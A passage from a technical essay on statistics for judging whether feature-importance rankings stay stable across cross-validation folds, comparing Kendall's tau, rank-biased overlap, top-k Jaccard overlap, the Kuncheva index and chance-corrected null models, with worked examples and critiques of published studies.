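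| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Stronger feature leads | Average contribution to tau | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

These figures assume that the two features' scores vary independently. Even a gap of two standard deviations, which most people would call a clear difference, contributes only 0.71. A profile with many similar scores will therefore have a low tau even if no individual score varies much.

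Conti and colleagues use these distances to calculate a number they call k-stability. The researcher sets a minimum distance, and k is the length of the longest list of top features in which every pair of features is at least that far apart. Researchers can use k to decide how many of the top positions to trust. In a test on synthetic data, k fell, as it should, when Conti and colleagues packed more features into the same range of importance.

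They then applied the measure to three explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and DiCE, on four real data sets, with 50 runs for each of 50 cases. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in every case on two of the data sets. SHAP returned the same scores in every run on those two, so the distance between neighbouring features was always 1. On the other two, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% and 96% of cases, and the lower-ranked features overlapped more than the leading ones.

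The experiment kept each model fixed, so it measured only the randomness of the explanation method. A method with no random element would get a perfect result however much its rankings changed after retraining. The same calculation could be applied to retrained models, but estimating a distribution would take dozens of them, and five folds give only five scores per feature.

With few folds, it is simpler to count how often each feature scores higher than the one ranked just below it. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* uses this measure, expressed as a share of resamplings. In the example, the average scaled scores are 6.67 for A, 6.33 for B, 3.33 for C, 2.33 for D and 1.33 for E. A is ahead of B in two folds out of three, B is ahead of C in all three, C is ahead of D in two, and D is ahead of E in two. A and B both score higher than C, D and E in all three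 folds. The data therefore support a leading group of two and a trailing group of three, but not much of an order within either group, which is more useful to know than a mean tau of 0.6.

Another option is to compute a confidence interval for each feature's rank, as *Confident Feature Ranking* does. In its simulations, the intervals became less informative as the true importances moved closer together, while the number of features made almost no difference. This fits the calculation above, which depends only on the gaps and the noise.

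### Noise in the tail

Tau also gives a swap between the last two features the same weight as a swap between the first two. Folds 1 and 3 differ by one swap of each kind, and each swap lowers tau by 0.2. But A and B together account for 13 of the 20 points in both folds, while D and E account for only 3.

In a long profile, most pairs are between features outside the top ranks. With 100 features, the top ten form 45 of the 4,950 pairs, and the other 90 form 4,005 (81%). If every fold ranked the top ten in the same order and the other 90 at random, tau would average only 0.19. That low value would mislead a researcher who needs only the top ten, because their ranking would be perfectly stable.

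The vehicle-sensor test in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* seems to show this pattern. It used ExCIR, an explanation method that scores a feature by how it relates to the model's outputs. Tau was 0.22 over all 20 features, but the top eight features stayed the same, and tau within them was 0.98 across the 100 bootstrap samples. The researchers conclude that the middle and lower ranks change while the top is stable.

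These figures can't all describe the same rankings. If the same eight of 20 features are always the top eight, each ranks ahead of the other twelve, which gives 8 × 12 = 96 concordant pairs. A tau of 0.98 over the 28 pairs within the top eight adds about 27. If the lower twelve were in random order, tau over the whole ranking would average about 0.65. Even if all 66 pairs among them were discordant, it would be (96 + 27 − 66)/190, or 0.30, so a value of 0.22 is impossible.

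The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from using different runs or different sets of features. A perfectly stable top eight is also surprising given the listed scores, because the second to tenth features lie between 0.119 and 0.111, and the eighth and ninth differ by only 0.001. So I would treat the contrast between 0.22 and 0.98 as an illustration of what can happen, not as a measurement.

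The same arithmetic works as a check on other papers. If the top $k$ of $n$ features are the same in two rankings without ties, at least $k(n-k)$ pairs are concordant, and tau can't be lower than

$$\frac{4k(n-k)}{n(n-1)} - 1$$

For $k = 8$ and $n = 20$, this gives a limit of 0.01 if nothing is known about the order within the top eight. The reported tau of 0.98 within the top eight raises the limit to 0.30.

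### Measures that give more weight to the top

The simplest remedy is to compute tau only for the top features, as the ExCIR study does. If the top features differ between folds, the researcher has to decide how to treat those that appear in only one list. Dropping such features removes the ones that moved the most, so the remaining tau tends to be too high.

Fagin's top-k distance keeps those features. It counts discordant pairs across two lists that may contain different features, ranking any feature missing from a list below every feature in it. For example, the top three features are A, B, D in fold 2 and B, A, C in fold 3. A and B are in opposite orders, which counts as one disagreement. D ranks above C in fold 2, where C is missing, and below C in fold 3, where D is missing, which counts as a second. The other four pairs are consistent, so the distance is 2. If two features are both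 in one list and both missing from the other, their order in the second list is unknown, and the researcher chooses a penalty between 0 and 1 for such pairs. With a penalty of 0, the largest possible distance is $k^2$, or 9 for lists of three.

Weighted tau keeps all the features but gives more weight to pairs that include features near the top of the ranking. In SciPy's default version, a pair at ranks $r$ and $s$ has the weight $1/r + 1/s$. SciPy calculates weighted tau twice, using the ranks from one profile each time, and averages the two results. For five features, swapping the first two lowers weighted tau from 1 to 0.67, while swapping the last two lowers it to 0.90. Ordinary tau is 0.8 in both cases.

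Average overlap takes the share of features that two lists have in common in their top 1, their top 2, and so on down to a chosen depth, then averages these shares. Features near the top have more influence because they count at nearly every depth. Folds 1 and 3 rank different features first, but they have the same two features in the top 2 and the same three in the top 3, so their average overlap to depth 3 is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

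Rank-biased overlap (RBO) uses the same shares but reduces their weight steadily with depth:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share in common at depth $d$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. A small $p$ puts most of the weight on the first few ranks. With $p = 0.9$, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight. That suits a list of a hundred genes but not a profile of five features, for which 59% of the terms' total weight would belong to depths beyond the end of the list.

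Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, chose RBO to study LIME explanations of text because they wanted a measure that penalizes a move from 1st to 10th place more than a move from 10th to 20th. Ordinary tau penalizes the second move slightly more, since it creates ten discordant pairs and the first creates nine. They also needed to compare lists with different items, because replacing a word in a document removes the old word from the explanation. In one of their examples, two harmless replacements, such as "becomes" for "gets", moved the word "joint" from 3rd to 11th place while the model's diagnosis stayed the same. Profiles from different folds normally contain the same features, so a measure that handles different items is needed only if each fold selects its own features or the researcher cuts the lists short.

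Burger and colleagues also wanted the measure to account for the importance scores. Standard RBO uses the ranks alone, so it can do this only roughly, through the choice of $p$.

The measures can give quite different impressions of the same three folds:

| Measure | Folds 1 and 2 | Folds 1 and 3 | Folds 2 and 3 | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
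| Spearman's correlation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Average overlap to depth 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| RBO with $p = 0.5$ | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

(For RBO, the two lists count as identical at every depth beyond five, since both then contain all the features.)

The last column matters because average overlap and RBO are not zero for random rankings. An RBO of 0.48 is only 0.09 above the random average here, although it may look like moderate agreement. That average depends on the number of features and on $p$, so a paper that reports RBO needs to give both.

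Giving more weight to the top ranks also penalizes swaps between nearly tied features there more heavily. A and B have almost the same average score, but their swap in fold 3 is the main reason RBO falls from 0.96 to 0.48. When the leading features have similar scores, a top-weighted measure can be less informative than ordinary tau. Researchers should also choose $p$ or the depth before looking at the results, because it is easy to try several values and report the most flattering one.

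## Top-k Jaccard overlap: agreement on the leading features

People who use attributions often need only the top of the list. A biologist with money to study ten genes does not care how the model ranks the other thousands. Top-k Jaccard overlap therefore compares only the $k$ highest-scoring features of each profile. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{r}{2k - r}$$

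Here $A$ and $B$ are the two top-k sets and $r$ is the number of features they share. The overlap ranges from 0, when the sets share no features, to 1, when they are identical.

Many papers report a simpler measure, the share of the $k$ features that the two sets have in common, $o = r/k$. The two are related by

$$J = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

Two top-ten lists with eight features in common have an overlap share of 0.8 but a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. With five in common, the values are 0.5 and 0.33. Papers use similar names for both measures, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing numbers. Converting one measure to the other is exact for one pair of profiles but only approximate for an average over several pairs.

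In the example with five features, the top three are A, B and C in folds 1 and 3, and A, B and D in fold 2. Folds 1 and 3 have an overlap of 1, and the other two pairs each have 0.5 (2/4), so the mean is 0.67.

| k | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean Jaccard overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, E | 0.73 | 0.68 |

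The order within the top k makes no difference. A and B change places in fold 3, but the overlap at $k = 2$ is still perfect. (The top-weighted rank measures in the previous section do respond to such swaps.)

The top-four overlap of 0.73 is hardly more than random rankings would give (last column), so it is not evidence that the top four are more stable than the top three.

### The chance level

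If two rankings are random, every set of $k$ features is equally likely to come out on top. With five features and $k = 3$ there are ten possible sets. Compared with any given set, one of the ten shares all three features, six share two and three share one. The average overlap is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.46$$

For $d$ features in total, the same calculation gives

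$$E[J] = \sum_{r} \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r}}{\binom{d}{k}} \cdot \frac{r}{2k-r}$$

The fraction with the binomial coefficients is the probability that two random sets share exactly $r$ features. A quick approximation to the expected overlap is $k/(2d-k)$, which is usually slightly too low. It gives 0.43 in the case above.

The chance level rises steeply with $k$. For the 19 electrodes of the EEG study, it is about 0.16 at $k = 5$, 0.37 at $k = 10$ and 0.66 at $k = 15$. At $k = 15$ the overlap can't fall below 11/19, or about 0.58, because any two sets of 15 electrodes out of 19 share at least 11. An overlap of 0.7 would therefore be good evidence of agreement on the top five electrodes but almost no evidence of agreement on the top 15.

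A single pair of lists can have a high overlap by chance. Two random top-five lists drawn from 19 electrodes share at least three electrodes 8% of the time, and at least four 0.6% of the time. As with Kendall's tau, random rankings are also an easy baseline to beat in cross-validation, because the models share most of their training data.

The chance level of the overlap share is $k/d$, so two random attribution maps share about 10% of their top 10% of features on average, whatever the number of features. Large accidental overlaps are rarer for images than for small tables. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the attributions of neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. For random maps, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.016 for the top 307 of the 3,072 values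 in a colour image from their data, compared with 0.20 for the top two of the 21 features in their smallest table. They suggest that accidental agreement is more likely for images because the top 10% contains so many values, which is true of the chance of sharing at least one value but not of the chance of a large overlap.

### The Kuncheva index

Ludmila Kuncheva proposed a correction for chance in 2007. Random sets share $k^2/d$ features on average, and identical sets share $k$. Her index measures how far the observed number has moved from the first value towards the second:

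$$\frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The chance-corrected overlap is 1 for identical sets, 0 on average for random sets and negative for sets that share fewer features than random sets would on average. It equals $(o - k/d)/(1 - k/d)$, so a reader can calculate it from a published overlap share $o$ if the paper gives $k$ and $d$.

In the example, the mean Kuncheva index is 1.00 for the top two features, 0.44 for the top three and 0.17 for the top four. The Jaccard overlap, by contrast, rises between $k = 3$ and $k = 4$.

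Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have and checked 15 published measures against them. None had all five. Jaccard overlap and the Kuncheva index each lack one:

| Property | Meaning | Jaccard | Kuncheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined | Works for sets of different sizes | Yes | No |
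| Strict monotonicity | Falls whenever the selection of features becomes more variable | Yes | Yes |
| Bounds | Has limits that do not depend on the number of features | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum | Reaches its highest value if all sets are identical, and only then | Yes | Yes |
| Correction for chance | Has the same average, normally 0, for all random selections | No | Yes |

To show why the last property matters, they repeated an experiment of Kuncheva's in which a procedure selects $k$ of ten features at random 100 times, and so has no stability. The Kuncheva index stayed close to 0 for every $k$, while uncorrected measures gave higher values for larger sets. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures on all 16,384 pairs of sets drawn from seven features. The only measure not corrected for chance differed strongly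 from all the others.

The Kuncheva index is not "fully defined", and how much this matters depends on the study. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) treats the property as optional because many studies fix $k$ in advance. With some models, however, the number of selected features is not set in advance and can change from fold to fold.

For such cases, Nogueira and her co-authors propose a measure with all five properties. It starts from how often each feature is in the selected set:

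$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

where $M$ is the number of sets, $\hat p_f$ is the share of sets that contain feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average size of a set. The numerator is the average variance of the selections, and the denominator is the variance to expect if the selection were random.

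In the example's top-three sets, A and B always appear and E never does, so each has a variance of 0. C is in two of the three sets and D is in one, so each has a variance of 1/3. The average variance over the five features is 0.133 and the denominator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the stability is 1 − 0.133/0.24 = 0.44. This equals the mean Kuncheva index, as it always does when every set has the same size.

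The measure is also equal to Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters. Nogueira and colleagues borrow the conventional cutoffs for rater agreement, which class values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. The link to kappa also provides confidence intervals, but these assume that the sets are independent. Sets from cross-validation folds are not independent, so the intervals will probably be too narrow.

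If $k$ is small compared with $d$, the correction changes little. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues, 2014) used 3,338 features to predict when heart failure patients would return to hospital, and compared the top 90 features across bootstrap samples. Two random sets of 90 would share only 2.7% of their features on average. The paper's method improved both Jaccard overlap and the Kuncheva index, which it calls the consistency index. These are nearly the same result, because with fixed $k$ and $d$ both measures depend only on the number of shared features.

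### Lift over chance

Another way to account for chance is to divide the Jaccard overlap by its chance level. The result is called the lift, and a lift of 1 means the agreement is no better than random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) applies the lift to a different kind of feature, the patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's internal activity. One language model describes each pattern in words, and another tests how well the description predicts when the pattern is active. The paper examines whether the best-scoring patterns stay the same when an arbitrary detail of this procedure changes.

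Lift suited them because the number of patterns they could score varied between conditions, which changed the overlap expected by chance. When they only drew a new random sample of example texts, the lift of the top ten and top twenty was near or below 1 for three of their four scoring methods. When they only reworded the descriptions, lift reached about 43 at $k = 10$ for two of the methods. The average scores looked stable in most conditions, so they could not have detected the changes in the leading patterns from the averages alone.

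The highest possible lift is 1 divided by the chance level, which makes some values hard to interpret. With 250 patterns, roughly the number the researchers aimed for, the chance level at $k = 10$ is 0.021 and lift can't exceed about 47, so a lift of 43 is close to perfect agreement. In the five-feature example, perfect agreement on the top four would give a lift of only 1.47.

The researchers recommend a lift of at least 2 as a pass mark. No result can pass if the chance level is above 0.5, as it is for the top 15 of 19 electrodes. But in a large pool the mark is very low. With 250 patterns, two top-ten lists that share a single pattern would pass with a lift of about 2.5. The Kuncheva index avoids both problems because perfect agreement is always 1.

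### A high overlap and a low one

Adekoya, Saeed and colleagues (2025) report high overlaps in *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction*. They trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and an XGBoost model, and combined them into a third model, IELF. They compared the top ten features across five folds on two data sets, Cleveland (303 patients) and Framingham (4,240 patients). Their measure, Overlap@10, is the overlap share, not the Jaccard overlap.

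The Cleveland data have 13 clinical attributes, such as age and type of chest pain. Encoding the categories as separate columns turns these into 25 model inputs. In the Framingham data, 15 attributes become 20 inputs. The definition of Overlap@10 leaves open which of these the researchers ranked, and the answer matters a great deal:

| Data set | Model | Overlap@10 | Kuncheva index if attributes were ranked | Kuncheva index if encoded inputs were ranked |
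|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | EBM | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Cleveland | XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Cleveland | IELF | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Framingham | EBM | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Framingham | XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Framingham | IELF | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

With 13 attributes, any two top-ten lists must share at least seven features, and random lists share 77% of their features on average, so IELF's 0.79 would be almost exactly what chance produces. With 25 inputs, the average for random lists is 0.40, and 0.79 would be fairly good. The paper discusses important features as whole attributes, which suggests 13, but the models were trained on the encoded inputs, which suggests 25.

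The researchers' conclusion that rankings were more consistent on the Framingham data holds whether there are 13 features or 25. In both cases, Kendall's tau also provides evidence that the Cleveland rankings agree to some extent. IELF's mean tau of 0.743 is at least 3.5 standard deviations above zero for either number of features, using the standard deviation of tau for a single pair of random rankings. Without the number of features, it is unclear what the overlap adds to this evidence.

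Varma, Paskov and colleagues (2021), in *A maximum flow-based network approach for identification of stable noncoding biomarkers*, report much lower values. They trained a model to distinguish people with autism from controls using 232,193 genetic variants. Across five folds, the model kept an average of about 436 variants and gave the rest a weight of exactly zero. The Jaccard overlap between the sets of variants it kept was between 0.205 and 0.248 for the ten pairs of folds, and the researchers conclude that the selected variants "vary drastically".

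But two random sets of 436 variants would share fewer than one on average, and the chance level is about 0.001. The sets in the study shared roughly 150 to 170. The lift is over 200, but the Kuncheva index (treating all the sets as the same size) is only about 0.34 to 0.40, which is poor on the scale above. The agreement is far too large to be luck, yet more than half of the variants in one fold's set are missing from each of the other folds' sets.

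A very low chance level is also easy to beat. If only 1,200 of the variants happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, and each fold selected 436 of those at random, the Jaccard overlap would average about 0.22, which is within the reported range. The result is therefore good evidence that the model consistently selects variants from the same small part of the genome data, but not that it identifies which variants in that part matter. Some of the correlations could be accidents of the samples that the folds share. Others could come from variants that people tend to inherit together, which is the researchers' explanation and calls for comparing groups of variants instead of single ones.

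The Kuncheva index does not solve this problem, because it also depends on the number of candidate features. Adding thousands of irrelevant features to a data set would raise the index even if the top-k sets stayed the same.

Varma and colleagues later reduced the data to 55 variants and repeated the cross-validation. The Jaccard overlap was then 1.0 for every pair of folds, but the researchers point out that this was only because all the models were given the same 55 variants. Kendall's tau, which ranged from 0.438 to 0.580, was still somewhat informative. The same problem can be harder to notice in other studies. If researchers narrow the features down to 12 before cross-validation and then report the overlap of the top ten, most of the agreement is guaranteed.

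### Choosing k

With a cutoff at $k$, the feature ranked $k$ counts fully and the next one doesn't count at all, even if their scores are almost equal. When one feature in the top $k$ is replaced by another, the overlap falls from 1 to $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.82 for the top ten, 0.5 for the top three and 0 for the top one. In the vehicle-sensor data from the previous section, any cutoff between the second and tenth places separates features that are practically tied.

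The result can therefore depend heavily on $k$. In the example, the mean overlap is 0.33 at $k = 1$, because A ranks first in two folds and B in the third, and 1.00 at $k = 2$. A researcher who tried several values and reported only $k = 2$ would make the model look perfectly stable. The best reason for choosing a particular $k$ is a practical one known before the results, such as the number of genes a laboratory can afford to test.

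If there is no such reason, researchers can report several values of $k$. Apicella and colleagues use the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features. The overlap share changed with the cutoff, but networks with different starting weights still generally agreed less than networks that differed only in the order of the training data. Reporting the chance level next to each value makes this check more informative, since some increase with $k$ is expected by chance alone.

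Setting $k$ as a percentage keeps the chance level similar across data sets. Akazan and Mbingui (2025), in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compare the top 40% of features over five folds. On a diamond data set with ten features, the chance level is 0.27 and every method had a mean Jaccard overlap of about 1.00. On images of handwritten digits with 64 features, the chance level is 0.25 and the overlaps ranged from 0.45 to 0.86. The two data sets therefore differ in stability and not just in size. The paper gives no chance levels, and without them a reader could easily overrate the 0.45, which corresponds to a Kuncheva index of about 0.38. It also cites Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown for its use of Jaccard overlap, although they criticise that measure for not correcting for chance.

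A third option is to let the scores determine $k$. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest number of features whose scores add up to a chosen share of the total, 80% in its experiments. In the five-feature example, the two leading features hold 65% of the total in every fold and the three leading ones hold 85%, so $k$ is 3 in every fold. The sets still differ, because the third feature is D in fold 2 and C in the other folds.

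The paper gives conditions for both. The number of features is stable if the running total passes the threshold by a clear margin and the scores vary little compared with that margin. The set is stable if every selected feature has a clear lead over every feature left out. These conditions make sense, but the proof for the number of features assumes that the scores vary independently and always add up to 1. Scores that vary can't meet both assumptions, because when one rises, another must fall. The conditions are therefore better as a guide to where instability is likely than as a guarantee of stability.

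The researchers repeated LIME and SHAP on a fixed model and counted how often a run produced exactly the same top-k set as the average of all the runs. Under this rule, one changed feature counts as a complete failure, which they acknowledge may be too strict. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit when two sets share some features. For the top three features in the example, only a third of the fold pairs have identical sets, but the mean overlap is 0.67.

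When the scores determine $k$, the sets can also differ in size. With a threshold of 40%, the rule selects only A in fold 1, both A and B in fold 2 because A holds only 35% of the total there, and only B in fold 3. The mean Jaccard overlap is 0.33. The Kuncheva index is undefined for sets of different sizes, but the measure proposed by Nogueira et al. still applies and gives 0.32.

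## Agreement when features are adjacent or correlated

Kendall's tau and top-k overlap treat every feature as a separate item, but neighbouring points in a recording often have nearly the same score, and a model can use two correlated features interchangeably. When features share scores, the measures can show high agreement by chance. They can also show low agreement after only a small shift in time or a swap between two nearly identical features.

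### Windows and the effective number of features

Occlusion usually hides a window of neighbouring points at once, which is known as contiguous perturbation. It measures one change in the output per window, so all the points in the window share that score. If windows overlap, each point typically gets the average score of the windows that cover it.

In a recording of 400 time points, a window of 50 points that moves 25 points at a time has 15 positions. The first 25 points lie only in the first window, the next 25 lie in the first and second windows, and so on. The scores are therefore identical within each stretch of 25 points, and the map's 400 scores form only 16 constant segments.

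If two folds use the same windows and no two segments have the same score, tau-b over the 400 points equals tau over the 16 segments. Each pair of segments contains 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of points, which are either all concordant or all discordant. Pairs within a segment are tied in both maps, so tau-b leaves them out and the factor of 625 cancels.

The extra points add no information, but they make the result look much more certain. The usual formula for random rankings gives tau a standard deviation of 0.033 for 400 features and 0.185 for 16. A tau of 0.2 would therefore be six standard deviations from zero with 400 features, but only about one with 16.

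Even a standard deviation of 0.185 for tau is too low, because neighbouring segments share a window. If the 15 window scores are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 0.22, roughly what 12 unrelated features would give, so the effective number of features is about 12. Each window also hides half of the signal that its neighbour hides, so neighbouring windows will often have similar scores, which lowers the effective number further.

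| Treated as separate features | Standard deviation of tau for random maps | A tau of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 time points | 0.033 | 6.0 |
| 16 segments | 0.185 | 1.1 |
| 16 segments, allowing for shared windows | about 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 8 segments, from windows that do not overlap | 0.289 | 0.7 |

Top-k overlap has the same problem. The top 50 points are the top two 25-point segments. If every pair of segments is equally likely to come first, two random maps share exactly one of their top two segments 23% of the time, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. With 400 unrelated points, an overlap that high would be more than eight standard deviations above the average. When the cutoff falls in the middle of a segment, the points included also depend on how the software breaks ties. For example, the top 40 points include only 15 of the 25 tied points in the second segment.

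Other methods can produce smooth maps too. Grad-CAM maps start as a coarse grid and are then enlarged, so a map from a 7 × 7 grid has at most 49 independent values, however many pixels the image has.

The inflation arises only when both maps are smooth. If one of them varies randomly from point to point, the usual formula is nearly right. This exception rarely applies when comparing folds, because the same method produces both maps.

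The argument also applies only to rankings of time points or pixels. If each window runs along time within one EEG channel, and the researcher averages the scores over time to rank 19 channels, the windows do not directly smooth the ranking, because none of them covers more than one channel. Neighbouring electrodes may still have similar scores if they pick up similar signals, but that similarity comes from the data and could affect any explanation method. A window that covered several channels would smooth the ranking directly.

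### Null models that keep the smoothness

A null model generates random maps to show how much agreement to expect by chance. The simplest one repeatedly shuffles all the positions of one map and recomputes tau each time. Shuffling destroys the map's smoothness, so the chance values of tau cluster too closely around zero.

This problem also arises when researchers compare maps of the brain. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (2025) describes two causes of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Some of it is biological, such as a gradual change in gene expression, and some comes from smoothing during image processing. Autocorrelation from either source reduces the true degrees of freedom and makes unrelated maps appear associated.

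For a time series, a simple remedy is block permutation, which cuts the map into blocks and shuffles them without changing the order inside each block. The blocks must be longer than the stretch over which scores are similar, but longer blocks can be arranged in fewer ways. Using sixteen blocks of 25 points would again treat the segments as independent. Four blocks of 100 points preserve more of the smoothness but can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

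A more direct method for occlusion is to shuffle the 15 window scores and rebuild the map from them. This keeps the smoothness that averaging creates, but not the similarity between the scores of windows that hide some of the same signal.

The same principle applies to resampling the data. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing observations in blocks when they depend on one another in time or space. Drawing them one at a time would break up that dependence.

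Brain maps need a spatial version of block permutation. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) uses a spin test, which projects the brain's surface onto a sphere and rotates the sphere at random. Each region then takes the value of the rotated region that lands closest to it. The new map has nearly the same values and smoothness as the original, but the values are in different places. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often a similarly smooth map would match the comparison map as well as the original does.

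Markello and Misic compared many such methods in *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps* (2021). Null models that ignored spatial autocorrelation consistently produced too many false positives. Those that preserved it produced fewer, but still too many. For maps divided into regions, *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, a page on the study's companion site, favours a spin test called the Cornblath method, although most of the spin tests gave very similar results.

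Researchers can check a null model on simulated maps before trusting it. NiSpace's *Null map performance* generates pairs of smooth maps that have no real relationship, so every p-value below 0.05 is a false positive. A sound test should produce false positives about 5% of the time. The same check would work for attribution maps if the simulated maps are about as smooth as the real ones.

### Agreement on the end of the recording

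A null model of this kind can rule out smoothness as the reason for agreement, but the agreement may still have little to do with the signal. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed short recordings inside larger frames filled with random noise. Each frame had four features, and the real signal occupied one of them for three fifths of the time. The researchers moved the signal to an early, middle or late position and used Kendall's tau to test whether the ranking of points within it stayed the same.

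The average tau across five data sets and three explanation methods was between 0.48 and 0.95 for an LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time. It was between −0.11 and 0.48 for the two other types of network. The researchers attribute the LSTM's much higher apparent consistency to its tendency to concentrate what it learns in the last time steps. This led the explanations to give high importance to the end of the frame regardless of where the signal was.

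Another of their measures shows how little a high tau can mean. Recall is the share of the signal's points that appear among the top-ranked points of the whole frame. A random ranking would score about 0.15 if the list is as long as the signal, because the signal fills 3/20 of the frame. These are the results for a data set on power demand with the signal in the first position:

| Network and explanation method | Mean tau between positions | Recall |
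|---|---|---|
| LSTM, feature permutation | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Transformer, feature ablation | −0.05 | 0.83 |

The explanation with almost perfect agreement missed nearly all of the signal, while the one with no agreement found most of it. A tau near zero may not be a fault here, since the points in the signal have no true order if they all matter about equally. The table omits recall for the other two positions because their values are identical to each other in every row, which suggests an error.

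The study compared positions of the signal, but the same thing could happen across cross-validation folds. If every fold's model favours the last time steps, tau will be high whatever the models have learned about the outcome. Retraining with shuffled outcomes, as suggested for Kendall's tau above, would help detect this.

### Small shifts in position

The opposite error occurs when a model relies on the same event in every fold but the important region moves slightly. Suppose the top 50 points form one block, which starts 25 points later in another fold. The two blocks share 25 points and cover 75 in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. In a two-second EEG segment with 400 points, this shift is an eighth of a second. A shift of 50 points would reduce the overlap to 0, as would a move to the other end of the segment.

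Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that comparing maps pixel by pixel makes image attributions look more fragile than they are. They studied changes to the input, such as added noise, not retraining. According to *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), several studies of this kind compare maps by top-k overlap, Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau. All three work this way, so a shift of even one or two pixels lowers the measured agreement.

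Kamath and colleagues propose measures called LENS that tolerate small shifts. If $S$ and $T$ are the top-k sets before and after the change, the usual overlap share is $|S \cap T|/k$. One of the LENS measures replaces it with

$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

where $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. In the example with time points, the plain overlap share is 25/50 = 0.5. A tolerance of 5 points on each side raises it to 0.6, and a tolerance of 25 raises it to 1. For tau and Spearman's correlation, the researchers first replace each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood.

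The tolerance makes a large difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they made small random changes to the images and compared a normally trained network's attributions before and after. A tolerance of three pixels raised the overlap share for Integrated Gradients from 0.26 to 0.71. They also tried choosing top pixels that were not close together. With both this spacing and the tolerance, the overlap share was 0.84.

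Counting nearby pixels as matches also raises the overlap expected by chance, and the published values are not corrected for this. Suppose two unrelated maps each scatter their top 1,000 pixels at random over an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Their exact overlap would average 0.02. With a tolerance of three pixels, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels, and together the squares cover more than 60% of the image, so the two maps would score above 0.6. The chance level is lower when the top pixels are clustered, because they cover less of the image, and higher when they are spread out. This may explain part of the result for another method, LRP, whose score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 when the researchers required the top pixels to be spread out.

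Smoothing a map before computing tau has a similar drawback, because it lowers the effective number of features. A researcher who uses a location-tolerant measure should therefore also apply it to unrelated maps, such as explanations of different images. The researcher should base the tolerance on the subject matter, such as how much the timing of a brain response normally varies, because a larger tolerance can never lower the score.

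Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from original and altered images. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with plain top-k overlap. This is weak evidence for the tolerant measure, because an answer counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. Answers counted for the tolerant measure if people found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered map.

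### Why correlated features change places

Features in tabular data have no positions, but correlated features can replace one another in a model. Sengupta and colleagues showed this by adding noisy copies of the most important feature to simulated household energy data. The original feature's share of the total TreeSHAP attribution fell from 41% with one copy to 5% with eight. The original and its copies together still had about 35%, so the information remained important even though each feature carrying it looked minor.

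*The Attribution Impossibility* sets a limit on what any ranking of such features can achieve. Its main theorem uses three definitions:

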